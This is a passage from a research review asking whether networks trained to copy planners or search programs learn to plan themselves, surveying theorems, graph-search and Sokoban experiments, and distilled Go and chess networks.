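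Richens and colleagues also tested agents that break the main assumption. They trained the agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, and at every goal length the agents failed completely at some goals. A simplified version of their method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to cover randomness and agents that see only part of their environment.

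The theorem is less informative about networks that copy a planner than its title suggests. A network that copies a chess program has only one goal, so playing chess well does not meet the theorem's conditions. A robot that has learned to follow many instructions is a better fit, but only if it also succeeds at combinations of goals that its teacher never demonstrated. The theorem gives no reason to expect this success from imitation.

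An agent can also meet the conditions without planning. Richens and colleagues say they proved only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. An enormous table listing the best action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem. An outsider could extract the transition probabilities from the table, but an agent could use it without predicting or comparing anything.

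The theorem also varies the goals while keeping the environment fixed. A student that can reach every square of the ring maze, in any order, must encode the ring's layout, but that encoding won't include a wall added later. Richens and colleagues note that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

The result helps the simplicity argument a little. The comparison in bits counted a world model as part of the planner's description. If a student needs that information anyway to reach many goals, learning to plan adds only a search procedure. This helps only if the student stores the information in a form that a search could use.

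### From nearby goals to distant ones

Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, ask when a policy that has mastered nearby goals will also reach distant ones. Their answer depends on planning invariance, which means that the policy takes the same action towards a distant goal as it would towards a good waypoint on the way. In the walled ring, a planning-invariant student at L1 moves up whether its target is the goal or only U2.

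They construct such policies from a distance d(s, g) between a state s and a goal g. The distance may differ between the two directions, but it must obey the triangle inequality, so that for any waypoint w,

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g).

Myers and colleagues consider a policy that always takes the action that leaves the shortest distance to the goal. They prove that if this policy is optimal for every pair of states less than c apart, it is optimal for every pair. The policy heads for a goal up to 2c away just as it would head for a waypoint about halfway there, a property called planning invariance. It can already reach that waypoint optimally, so it can make trips of up to 2c, and the same reasoning then covers 4c, 8c, and so on. Without planning invariance, mastering nearby goals does not guarantee success at distant ones.

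The theorem makes the strong assumption that the policy has mastered every short trip from every state. It covers longer trips that combine familiar states in new ways, but not states that the policy has never seen. In practice, errors also build up over longer trips. If a policy always succeeds on trips of up to 10 moves, and each doubling of the distance multiplies its success rate by 0.9, it succeeds on 73 per cent of 80-move trips. With a factor of 0.5, it succeeds on 12.5 per cent.

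Myers and colleagues summarise this with reach, the sum of the success rates over all distances, which becomes infinite when the factor is 0.5 or more. Reach can be infinite even when success on long trips is rare. With a factor of 0.5, the same policy would succeed on fewer than 2 per cent of trips of 640 moves.

These policies learn by reinforcement, but the proof does not depend on how they acquired their short-range skill. It would also apply to a student that acquired the skill by copying, if the student's architecture enforced the triangle inequality. Such a student would reach distant goals by comparing stored distances, without searching when it acts. Like the stored values in the ring maze, these distances would be out of date if a wall were added. A student that solves longer routes than any in its training data may therefore have learned a consistent set of distances rather than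 how to plan.

### Planning in a learned model compared with imitation

*World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) compares an explicit planner with an imitator on many tasks that share an environment but have different rewards. For example, a robot might have to make tea or wash up in the same kitchen. Each learner gets K training episodes. The imitator sees an expert's actions on each task but not the rewards. The planner explores without seeing an expert, learns how the environment responds to its actions, and works out what to do when it receives a task.

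If the planner knows the reward for each task, its shortfall from the best possible performance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, however many tasks there are. For any imitator, by contrast, there is some set of tasks on which the average shortfall is at least of the order of

H × |S| × |C| / K,

up to a maximum of H, where H is the number of steps in an episode, |S| the number of states and |C| the number of tasks. With 10,000 demonstrations, 100 tasks leave 100 demonstrations for each, and 1,000 tasks leave only ten. Whatever the planner learns about the kitchen helps with every task, while a demonstration of making tea may not help the imitator wash up.

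The planner has the better guarantee only when there are a great many tasks. Zhang and colleagues put the threshold at around H⁴|S||A|/ε, where H is the number of steps in a task, |S| the number of states, |A| the number of actions and ε the acceptable shortfall. For ten-step tasks with 20 states, five actions and an acceptable shortfall of one, that is about a million tasks, ignoring constant factors. The planner must also be able to evaluate success on tasks it has not seen. If it has to learn each task's reward separately, it loses its advantage.

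If demonstrations of one task contain no information about what counts as success in another, learning to plan would not help a copying network with the second task, because it would still have no goal to plan for.

In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues prove a second theorem, about what a policy can represent. The reward changes smoothly from task to task, but the best action switches back and forth 2|A| times. A policy that scores each action with a polynomial in the task's features cannot follow all the switches if the polynomial's degree is below |A|, no matter how many demonstrations it trains on. The planner avoids this problem because it stores only the environment's dynamics and a description of the rewards, and compares the actions once it knows the task.

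Large neural networks can represent much more complicated functions than these polynomials, so a student might still memorise every switch. But learning to compare the actions in its forward pass could use far less of its capacity. In that case, the pressure towards compact solutions that Krueger relies on would favour planning.

*Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (Han, Bao and colleagues, 2025) found a practical advantage for planning in a simulated driving task. The researchers gave two learners the same four recordings of a car driving to a target about 14 metres away. One learned a policy that imitated the recordings. The other learned which outcomes the driver seemed to prefer, and planned towards them using a simple model of the car that the researchers supplied. Both also practised in the simulator. The recorded drives all started within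 a metre of the same point, but in the test the learners started anywhere in a square 40 metres wide.

The planner handled many more of these starting positions than the imitating policy, even though it could look at most three metres ahead and relied on learned value estimates beyond that. Han and colleagues built the planning procedure in, so the experiment shows how much a student could gain from planning but is no evidence that one would learn to plan by copying.

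## Experiments that train networks on solved planning problems

Several research groups have tested whether training on a planner's decisions produces a planner, which none of these theorems settles. They generate and solve problems by computer, train a network on the solutions, then test it on new problems, which are sometimes harder than any in training. Some groups show the network only the finished plan, some add the steps of the search that found it, and some add the state that each action leads to.

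### A plan with only one decision

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a path-finding problem that looks trivial. Several arms run outwards from a central starting point, and the goal is the end of one arm. The student receives a shuffled list of links, the start and the goal, and must write out the path. Here is a small example of this "path-star" task:

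```
7 → 3 → 9 → 4
7 → 5 → 1 → 8
```

The start is 7 and the goal is 8. The student receives the links in random order, such as 9→4, 7→5, 1→8, 3→9, 7→3, 5→1, and the right answer is 7, 5, 1, 8. Only the first move requires a choice, between 5 and 3. The easiest way to choose is to work backwards from the goal. The path reaches 8 from 1, 1 from 5, and 5 from 7, so the first move is to 5.

Language models usually train by teacher forcing, in which the network predicts each item of the correct answer given the correct items before it. When the network has to predict 1, its input already includes 7 and 5, so it only needs to find the one link that starts at 5. It can then find 8 from the link that starts at 1. Neither step uses the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer.

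Once the student has mastered this look-up, only the first move still contributes much to its loss. To get that move right, it has to chain several backward look-ups. If the chain has four stages and the student could use any of ten operations at each, there are 10,000 combinations, of which perhaps one reliably gives the right move. Gradient descent works by small improvements, but getting only some of the look-ups right is no better than getting none right.

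The paths had at least five nodes. The researchers trained three networks on 200,000 graphs of the same shape with different labels: a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. On new graphs with two arms and five-node paths, the networks found the path 49 to 50 per cent of the time. With five arms they succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, and with ten arms 8 to 10 per cent. Choosing an arm at random would succeed about as often. When the researchers supplied a random first move, the networks followed that arm to its end at least 95 per cent of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

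In the small example, a student like this would get the first move right half the time and the second and third moves right every time. It would agree with the teacher on 83 per cent of moves, and so could look like a good imitator, while solving only half the problems. Its errors don't build up along the path. Given the correct first move, the small transformer did almost as well on paths of length 40 as on short ones. The failures come from the first move, as in the worst case for Ross and Bagnell's bound.

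The result also counts against the argument from simplicity. Recording the correct arm for 200,000 two-arm graphs takes 200,000 bits, and the rule "follow the links back from the goal" should take far fewer. Yet the networks fitted their training graphs perfectly without learning the rule, which suggests that they memorised the first moves. Hubinger and colleagues had warned that training may never find a search algorithm if small improvements don't lead to it, and this seems to be an example.

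The networks can learn the task when the training changes. When they wrote the path backwards, from goal to start, all three scored above 96 per cent on graphs with up to ten arms, but this version makes every step a simple look-up and no longer contains a decision. Another variant keeps the original order but replaces the earlier correct nodes with uninformative placeholders, so that the network cannot use the cheat. With this change, the pretrained GPT-2 solved at least 97 per cent of five-node problems with two, five or ten arms, but failed completely on two arms of 20 nodes and on 20 arms. The small transformer solved only the easiest graphs, and Mamba solved none.

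In one case that the researchers followed closely, GPT-2 learned the last nodes of the path first, as one would expect if it was working backwards. To write the first node, it apparently had to compute the rest of the path internally, which is look-ahead, though only along a single path.

Training the student on the whole path also mattered. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 to output only the first node, it again did no better than chance. The later nodes seem to help the model learn the chain of look-ups, provided it cannot read them off from one another.

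The researchers did not test very large models, and they note that a model that had already learned path-finding step by step might solve the task. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) points out that training with placeholders did not work consistently, but still counts it as evidence that teacher forcing is the problem. The task has since become a test for other training methods. For example, *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* (2025) uses it to evaluate networks that predict several words at once.

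### Students that do learn to search graphs

Saparov and colleagues (2024) had more success in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*. Their networks receive a list of one-way links, a start and a goal, and output only the next node on a path to the goal. They grade each problem by the number of steps the network must search to find the right move, which is three in the small path-star example.

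Researchers trained the same six-layer transformer on three kinds of graph, using 883 million examples each time. The first set contained random graphs, nearly all of which need only one or two steps of search. The model trained on them did badly on problems that need five steps, even though a few such problems had appeared in training. The second set contained star graphs with varying numbers and lengths of arms, and the model trained on these did reasonably well on other graphs, but not perfectly. For the third set, the researchers designed the graphs so that simple heuristics would fail and every search depth would be equally common. The model trained on this set answered almost perfectly on all three kinds of graph.

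Like these students, the GPT-2 that Bachmann and Nagarajan trained on the first node alone had no later steps to copy from, but it failed. One likely reason is that its training problems were less varied. Bachmann and Nagarajan kept the arms the same length within each experiment, whereas Saparov and colleagues mixed easy and hard problems, so a student could learn to search one step and then extend the method. They also used over 4,000 times as many distinct graphs, and their network could read the list of links in both directions. The two papers don't show which of these differences matters most.

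Saparov and colleagues also worked out how the successful student searches. For each node, it stores a set of nodes reachable from that node, and each layer merges sets. If the set for node 1 contains node 3, and the set for node 3 contains node 5, the layer can add node 5 to the set for node 1. The sets can double in size at every layer, so a few layers are enough for a fairly deep search. This method is close to the parallel method for mazes described earlier, and the student learned it without being explicitly taught.

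To check this, the researchers altered individual attention weights and inputs on 2,000 problems and traced which changes affected the answer. The merging procedure accounted for almost all of the trained network's answers and did not appear in a network with random weights. The researchers add that the network may also use heuristics on some problems.

This student is a better candidate for a planner than one that follows a single line of moves, because the sets show which possible moves can reach the goal. But learned planning requires revision, and this student works out everything in parallel, without ever forming a plan that it later replaces.

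When Saparov and colleagues trained a student on problems that needed up to 12 steps of search, it learned a real search procedure that also solved problems that needed 13 or 14 steps, but none that needed more. The network had enough layers to search deeper, but many of its merges did not use the largest sets available, because the training problems never required it to.

For eight-layer networks trained on 236 million examples, the share of training runs that succeeded fell towards zero as the graphs grew. On graphs with 31 nodes, larger networks did not clearly need less training than smaller ones. The networks were tiny by current standards, and the researchers say that much larger ones, or training that starts with easy problems, might do better.

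Training on problems that are too hard can teach a network the wrong method. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) study a simplified transformer that decides whether two nodes are connected. They prove that a network with L layers can do this exactly for graphs up to 3ᴸ steps across, which is nine steps for two layers and 27 for three. Graphs within this limit push training towards the exact algorithm, while larger ones push it towards a heuristic that counts each node's links. When the researchers removed the larger graphs from the training data, both the simplified network and ordinary transformers learned the algorithm.

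If copied plans work the same way, a teacher with a very long horizon could be a poor choice for a shallow student network. The student cannot reproduce the search behind the teacher's hardest decisions, and training it to match those decisions may reward it for learning a heuristic instead.

### How one network finds a path through a tree

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer on 150,000 trees of 16 nodes each to write the path from the root to a given leaf. On 15,000 new trees, it wrote the whole path correctly 99.7 per cent of the time.

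This student also trained on finished plans but didn't learn the Clever Hans cheat, probably because a random tree keeps branching. There are usually more decisions to make after the first move, and each one pushes the student to learn how to use the goal. Some goals are also only a step or two away, which makes the method easier to discover. This explanation fits both experiments, but neither tested it directly.

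The network finds the path backwards from the goal. Suppose node 1 leads to 2 and 3, node 2 leads to 4 and 5, and the goal is 5. The first layer combines each node with its parent, so the position for 5 also stores that 5 comes from 2. In the next layers, attention heads start at the goal and climb one level at a time, from 5 to 2 and then from 2 to 1. This gives the first move, from 1 to 2. With six layers, the network can climb at most five levels.

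Probes support the first part of this account. A probe could decode each link perfectly from the position of its end node after the first layer, but almost no links before that layer.

To test the climbing, Brinkmann and colleagues used a stricter form of activation patching. They replaced one head's output with its output on a different tree, where the same node stood at the same height above the goal. If the head passes on only the identity of that node, the swap should make no difference. It made almost none on paths of up to five links. On longer paths, swapping the outputs of the heads in the last two layers made the network give wrong answers with high confidence, so those heads must do something else there.

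In these harder cases, the network climbs from several other nodes at the same time and joins the pieces of path. It also checks whether the next nodes are leaves, since a leaf that isn't the goal is a dead end. The network therefore uses an exact procedure for nearby goals and a heuristic for goals too far away for that procedure.

Testing the network on new trees of the same size would not have revealed this mixture, because its score was nearly perfect. The procedure is also not planning in the full sense. Each node has only one parent, so the network can find the path from the root by climbing back from the goal, without ever choosing between branches.

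### Copying a robot planner

Christoffersen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents*, copied a planner that has to act without knowing everything. A simulated robot starts in a building with three coloured shapes on the floor. It must find a hint that shows which shape is right, go to that shape and choose it. It fails if it chooses too early, picks the wrong shape or hits a wall.

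The teacher is a planner that uses information from the simulator to keep track of where the hint could be. It plans a route to the most likely place and plans again if the hint isn't there. The student sees only two images at each step, a close view and a small map, and has a memory of what it saw before. It trains mainly on the teacher's runs, but also on its own successful runs when these were at most about 10 per cent longer than the teacher's, so it isn't purely copying finished plans.

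In buildings with three to six rooms, the same sizes used in training, the student succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. Networks trained by reward alone never exceeded 5 per cent. One of them found the hint almost every time but didn't learn to use it.

The researchers then tested a single trained student in larger buildings, with 50 trials for each size. It succeeded in 80 per cent of trials with eight rooms, 50 per cent with 12 and 36 per cent with 18. The paper's abstract gives a success rate of over 75 per cent for buildings with more rooms than in training, but this is true only of the eight-room buildings.

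A student with a memorised route for each building would have failed much sooner. But success declines faster than it would with a fixed risk of error in each room. At the risk per room implied by the eight-room result, success would be about 72 per cent with 12 rooms and 60 per cent with 18. Either the student's choices get worse in large buildings, or something else about those buildings, such as longer walks between rooms, adds to the risk.

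The task is also a weak test of planning. A student that followed a rule such as "visit the nearest place you haven't checked, then go to the shape in the hint" would often behave much like the planner. Following the rule does require memory, and the student must delay its irreversible choice until it has seen the hint, which is useful in itself. Christoffersen and colleagues did not test whether the student predicts where its moves will lead.

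### Writing out the search

A finished plan leaves out the dead ends the planner tried, but training data can include them. Depth-first search, for example, follows one branch to its end and then goes back to a branch it hasn't tried. In the path-star example, it might visit the nodes in the order 7, 3, 9, 4, 5, 1, 8.

This removes the hard first decision. At node 7 the student may write either 3 or 5, because both are valid ways to begin the search. If it picks the wrong arm, it reaches a dead end at 4 and then tries 5. No single step requires look-ahead, so the student only needs to keep track of which nodes it has visited and which of them still have an untried branch.

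Saparov and colleagues trained transformers to continue records of this kind by predicting the next node from the graph and the nodes visited so far. Three layers were enough for every graph size they tried, so the number of layers needed no longer seemed to grow with the problem. Learning still became harder as the graphs grew. At 35 nodes, larger networks needed fewer examples than smaller ones but more computation overall.

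Another version of the task split each step in two. The student first chose a visited node that still had an unvisited neighbour, then named that neighbour. With four layers it again did poorly on larger graphs, and a bigger network did not help.

In these tests, the student predicts one step at a time from a correct record of the earlier steps. Running a whole search is harder because the student has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. Some mistakes would only waste time, but adding a link that doesn't exist could make the final path invalid.

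The written steps can also describe a method that avoids dead ends. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies a student that first writes the path from the goal to the root of a tree and then reverses it. In the path-star example, it would write 8, 1, 5, 7, followed by 7, 5, 1, 8. The student never has to choose between branches, but it must detect when it has reached the root and start writing the path in reverse. The paper proves that gradient descent can teach a transformer to do this in the same kind of tree that Brinkmann and colleagues used. Their network had no room to write the backward path and learned to compute it internally.

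A student that writes search steps adopts the search in the sense that the text and the network together carry it out. But the network itself may learn less about planning than one that has to give the answer directly. A student that can always explore the wrong arm and come back does not need to learn the backward look-ups, and without its written record it might choose the first move at random. Training on search records could therefore produce a system that plans well by writing out its search, even though the network hardly looks ahead within a forward pass.

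The student may also write something that looks like a search but get its answer another way. Better answers would not rule this out, because extra text gives a network more computing steps whatever the text contains. A test has to change the content of the steps and see whether the answers change. Saparov and colleagues' experiments don't test this because they scored only the next step in the record, but a study of students that draw the results of their actions does test it.

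### Writing out the consequences

A student can also learn to state what each action will do before it acts. In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this with invented recipes. The student starts with a collection of items, including some useless distractions, and has to combine items to make a target item. In one recipe, a Crystalgrain and a Glowfern make a Quartz Solution, which may then be an ingredient in something else.

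The researchers trained two versions of a language model from scratch, so neither had prior exposure to planning. One learned to output the next action directly. The other learned to write out the relevant recipes and how the items would change before acting. Both were tested on new combinations of familiar items. On tasks of one to five steps, the direct version had an average success rate of 89.5 per cent, compared with 98.9 per cent for the version that wrote out the changes. The gap grew to 39 percentage points on tasks of six to eight steps and 46 points on longer ones. The direct version learned faster at first, but its performance on new tasks levelled off at a lower rate.

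This is good evidence that the written steps help. It is less clear that predicting states is the reason, because the text also breaks the target down into its ingredients and puts them in order. A student that copies the text is copying much of the planning procedure as well as a world model.

Men and colleagues then varied the length of the training plans. In the results below, a task counts as solved if the student succeeds at least once in eight attempts.

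A student network trained only on short plans solved 93 per cent of short tasks, under 1 per cent of middle-length tasks and none of the long ones. Its training data included parts of the longer tasks, but it could not combine them. Adding 5 per cent of the available middle-length plans to the training data raised its success rate on middle-length tasks to 52 per cent.

The effect was weaker for long tasks. A student trained on all the short and middle-length plans solved 2.7 per cent of them, and adding 5 per cent of the long plans raised this to 11.5 per cent. With half of the long plans in training, success reached 78.5 per cent. The reported rise from zero to 11.5 per cent uses a different baseline, students that had seen only short plans.

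A general planner could break a target into ingredients, and those into further ingredients, for as many levels as necessary. If the students had learned to do this from short plans, they should not have failed the long tasks so completely. They may have learned a procedure that works only up to a familiar length, or they may have had trouble with the length itself, since a long task requires them to keep track of more text than they ever saw at once in training.

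The quality of the plans mattered too. Students did equally well whether the good plans followed one format or four. But when the training mixture contained twice as many poor patterns as good ones, success on middle-length and long tasks fell almost to zero. Men and colleagues attribute this to accumulated errors. However, the poor demonstrations also went straight to an action without any reasoning, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of bad decisions from the effect of learning not to write out reasoning.

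### Predicting the board in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push against a wall may make the puzzle impossible. *Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) trained a model to solve Sokoban puzzles. The model can produce both text and images. After each proposed move, it draws the board it predicts will result and uses the drawing to choose the next move.

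Two networks started from the same model and learned from a program's solutions to puzzles with two boxes, but only one was trained with images. Both were tested on puzzles with four boxes. When they saw the real board only once every five moves, the network trained with images solved 40 per cent of the test puzzles and the other solved 2 per cent. When they saw the real board only at the start, they solved 19 per cent and zero, respectively.

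The researchers then changed the images while the trained student was working, again showing it the real board every five moves. Its success rate fell from 40 per cent to 1 per cent with blank images, and to zero when they repeated the last real board instead of the predicted one. With perfectly accurate images, it rose to 43 per cent. The student's success clearly depends on what the images show. Blank images might have confused it only because they were unlike anything in training, but the repeated boards were ordinary pictures of the puzzle that showed the wrong position.

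The student described so far follows a single line of moves. The researchers also trained versions that consider alternatives, using the same solved puzzles with extra branches added. One version occasionally tries a different push, finds that it would make the puzzle unsolvable, and rejects it. Another produces two complete plans and chooses between them.

On puzzles designed to contain traps, when the network saw the real board only at the start, comparing two plans raised success from 22 to 60 per cent with two boxes and from 39 to 48 per cent with three. With four boxes, success fell from 27 to 24 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance with 100 puzzles. The version that rejects single pushes raised success from 27 to 32 per cent on the same four-box puzzles, and from 22 to 32 per cent on another set where several pushes are possible but some lead to dead ends.

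These demonstrations show the student every part of planning, including revision, but copying them did not make it a good judge of its plans. The researchers tested a version trained on a mixture of single plans and comparisons. In three-box trap puzzles where it compared two plans, it predicted that the first would fail 32 per cent of the time, but that plan failed 61 per cent of the time.

Further training that rewarded the student for solving puzzles improved its judgement of when to draw a second plan. It then did so only when it predicted that the first would fail, and the first plan failed in at least 95 per cent of those cases. Its success rate on the harder test puzzles rose from 30 to 41 per cent, while the version that tries single pushes improved from 30 to 50 per cent. Here the student learned the steps of a planning procedure by copying and then learned from reward when to use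 them.

### How far the students got beyond their training

The studies use different problems and networks, so their success rates don't show which kind of data is best. Comparisons within a study are the fairest, and both experiments with predicted states found a large advantage over copying actions alone. The studies here include no such comparison for written searches on whole problems, only evidence that each step needs less depth.

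None of these networks came close to the unlimited planning that worried Krueger. When researchers tested them on longer horizons than those in training, performance usually dropped quickly, even if the network had learned a search procedure. But these systems were small or narrowly trained, and a more broadly trained model might extend a procedure to longer horizons.

| Study | What the student trained on | Test | Result |
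|---|---|---|---|
| Bachmann and Nagarajan | Finished paths in star graphs | New graphs of the same shape | About 50% with two arms and 20% with five, no better than chance |
| Saparov and colleagues | Correct next moves, up to 12 steps of search | Deeper searches | Works for 13 and 14 steps, but no further |
| Brinkmann and colleagues | Finished paths in 16-node trees | New trees of the same size | 99.7% |
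| Christoffersen and colleagues | Planner's runs in 3 to 6 rooms, plus the student's own best runs | 8, 12 and 18 rooms | 80%, 50% and 36% |
| Saparov and colleagues | Records of depth-first search | Next step in new records | Three layers are enough, but larger graphs are harder to learn |
| Men and colleagues | Recipe plans of up to five steps | Plans of nine or more steps | 0% |
| Men and colleagues | All shorter plans and half of the long ones | New plans of nine or more steps | 78.5% in eight attempts |
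| *Train an Imaginative Agent* | Two-box Sokoban solutions, with or without predicted images | Four boxes, real board every five moves | 40% with images, 2% without |

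## How well networks distilled from game search play without it

The student networks in those experiments were mostly small and learned from puzzles with short solutions. Board-game programs have produced much stronger students. Many of these programs combine a network with a tree search, so researchers can switch off the search and measure how well the network plays alone.

### A network that learns from its own search

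AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the company DeepMind, had no outside teacher. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started with a network that had random weights and made it play against itself. For each position, the network outputs a probability for every move and a value, which estimates who will win. Both outputs guide a Monte Carlo tree search like the one in the Hex program described earlier. The difference is that the bonus for rarely tried moves now also depends on the network. It is proportional to

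P / (1 + N),

where P is the network's probability for the move and N the number of times the search has tried it. For example, a move with a probability of 0.60 that the search has tried five times gets the same bonus as an untried move with a probability of 0.10. When the search reaches a new position, the network's estimate of its value replaces the Hex program's random play to the end of the game.

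After 1,600 simulations, the visit counts usually put more weight on strong moves than the network's probabilities did. Training then moves the probabilities towards the visit counts and the network's value estimate towards the result of the game. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which produce better targets. Anthony and colleagues, who built the Hex program, call this kind of loop expert iteration, and AlphaZero uses it too.

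The ring-shaped maze shows how repeated rounds of search and training can replace a long search with a single forward pass. Suppose each search looks only one move ahead, and the network at first gives every square except the goal the same value. In the first round, searches from L3 and U4 find the goal, and training raises the network's values for those two squares. In the second round, searches from L2 and U3 reach these higher-valued squares. After four rounds, the network picks the right move even from U1, four moves from the goal.

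This network has stored the results of many short searches, so it still doesn't plan. Go has too many positions to store, so a Go network has to learn something that also works in new positions. That might be a large collection of patterns, some look-ahead inside the forward pass, or both.

### How much strength remains

Elo ratings describe how often one player beats another. A gap of 200 points means the stronger player wins about 75 per cent of the time. Each rating is relative to the pool of players it was calculated from, so the ratings below can be compared only within the same pool.

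| Pool | Player | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's internal tournament (Go) | AlphaGo Zero | 3,055 | 5,185 |
| Scale of professional Go ratings, estimated | KataGo | 2,738 | 4,500 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' tournament (chess) | AlphaZero | 1,777 (policy), 1,992 (value) | 2,470 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' tournament (chess) | Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 (policy), 2,418 (value) | 2,858 |
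| Ruoss and colleagues' tournament (chess) | Transformer trained on Stockfish's judgements | 2,299 | 2,711 (Stockfish itself) |

AlphaGo Zero's network was 2,130 Elo points weaker without search. At that gap, it would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. But with a single forward pass per move, it was only 89 points behind AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten the European champion two years earlier using a search that ran on 176 graphics processors.

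Networks can also become strong without copying a search. Silver (2016) reported that the original AlphaGo's networks, which learned from human games and self-play, played as well without look-ahead as Go programs that simulated thousands of random games.

KataGo is an open-source Go program that trains in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate that KataGo's network alone plays like a weak professional, and that with 512 simulations per move, KataGo is more than 600 rating points above the best human player. They got these figures by chaining together results between different programs, so the errors may add up.

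The chess transformer in the last row learned from a search that it did not guide. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the chess program Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which gave them 15.3 billion examples. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters and 16 layers, predicts Stockfish's estimate for a given position and move. To play, it runs once for each legal move, about 30 times per turn, and picks the move with the highest prediction.

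The student's rating was 412 points below that of its teacher, Stockfish, so it would score about nine points in 100 games against it. The student did better on chess puzzles, fully solving 95.4 per cent of 10,000, almost the same as AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training data.

The paper's claim of grandmaster strength is based on fast games against people on Lichess, where the network reached a rating of 2,895. Against bots on the same site, it reached only 2,299. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions while bots play on, that people and bots rarely play each other, and that bots punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

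The network also had help from Stockfish when it played on Lichess. In winning positions it sometimes switched between different ways to win and never finished the game, so the researchers let Stockfish choose among its five best moves if all five seemed almost certain to win and Stockfish agreed. The training data may explain this apparent failure to plan. Every forced checkmate counted as a 100 per cent chance of winning, whether it took three moves or five, so even a planner with this objective would have no reason to prefer the faster one.

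Ruoss and colleagues report that the later transformers in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, outperform theirs at a similar size while using less computation. One of these transformers finds the only drawing move in a fortress, a position where the weaker side can hold out indefinitely, and correctly evaluates the position as a draw. Search has trouble with fortresses because the attacker can keep making harmless moves for longer than the search can look ahead. A network can recognise the arrangement of pieces, so some good judgements about the distant future need no look-ahead.

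### Trading training for search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far extra training can replace search. He trained about 200 agents with AlphaZero's method to play Hex on boards of different sizes, then varied how much they searched during play. On a nine-by-nine board, each tenfold increase in training compute let an agent reach the same rating with about one-fifteenth of the compute during play. This continued until the search considered only a single position.

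Replacing search with extra training takes more compute at first. Suppose the original training used as much compute as a million moves of play. Ten times as much training uses an extra nine million moves' worth, and each later move uses fourteen-fifteenths less compute, so the savings equal the extra training after about 9.6 million moves. Jones's explanation is that a search has to improve only one decision, while training has to improve decisions across all the positions that might come up.

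Jones also looked for sudden jumps in strength, which might show that a network had found some key insight, but strength rose smoothly with compute. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. One would expect a growing collection of heuristics to produce smooth progress, whereas a network that discovered how to plan might improve suddenly. But Jones's main results came from agents that also searched 64 positions per move, and he took the best of many agents at each level of compute. Either choice could hide a jump in a single network's strength.

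Jones noticed that an agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. The same would happen if each player drew a quantity of random numbers proportional to its compute and the highest number won. Perhaps each agent has a pool of strategies that grows with compute, though Jones says his evidence can't rule out coincidence.

### Why strength does not reveal the mechanism

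A chess game soon reaches positions that nobody has recorded, so a network that plays well cannot be relying on memorised positions. It could still be using a very large number of heuristics. A student network with 270 million parameters can store many more of them than a person could list, and they may combine correctly in positions it has never seen.

Solving puzzles does not show that a network plans either, even when the solution is several moves long. The network chooses one move, receives the opponent's reply and then chooses again from the new position, so it never has to produce the whole sequence in advance. A network with accurate value estimates could solve a five-move puzzle by choosing each move separately.

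More layers might allow a network to search deeper. Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed at nine million. Accuracy on puzzles was 55 per cent with two layers, 80 per cent with eight, 81 per cent with 16 and 80 per cent with 32. The gain from two to eight layers may not come from search, because a network also needs layers to recognise complex patterns.

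Mistakes are more informative, because heuristics and planners should fail in different kinds of positions. Heuristics should fail when a familiar-looking position has unusual consequences, even if those consequences are only a move or two away. A planner should avoid these mistakes but fail when the important event lies beyond its horizon, or when it misjudges the positions at the end of its search.

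### Chess with unfamiliar pieces and rules

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network of the same size on Stockfish's best moves. The network outputs its move in one forward pass and isn't restricted to legal moves. Before training, they removed every position that only pawn promotion could produce, such as a board with three white queens, and later tested the network on such positions.

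All the network's moves were legal in 1,000 ordinary puzzles. Its moves were legal 99.6 per cent of the time in puzzles with the excluded kinds of position, 96 per cent in shuffled starting positions, and 90 per cent on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights.

All four illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles involved a pinned piece, a piece that cannot move without exposing its own king. To see that such a move is illegal, a player has to consider the board after it. The network made this mistake in only four of the 342 puzzles that contained a pinned piece, so it had learned the rule fairly well, though possibly as a pattern of pieces on a line.

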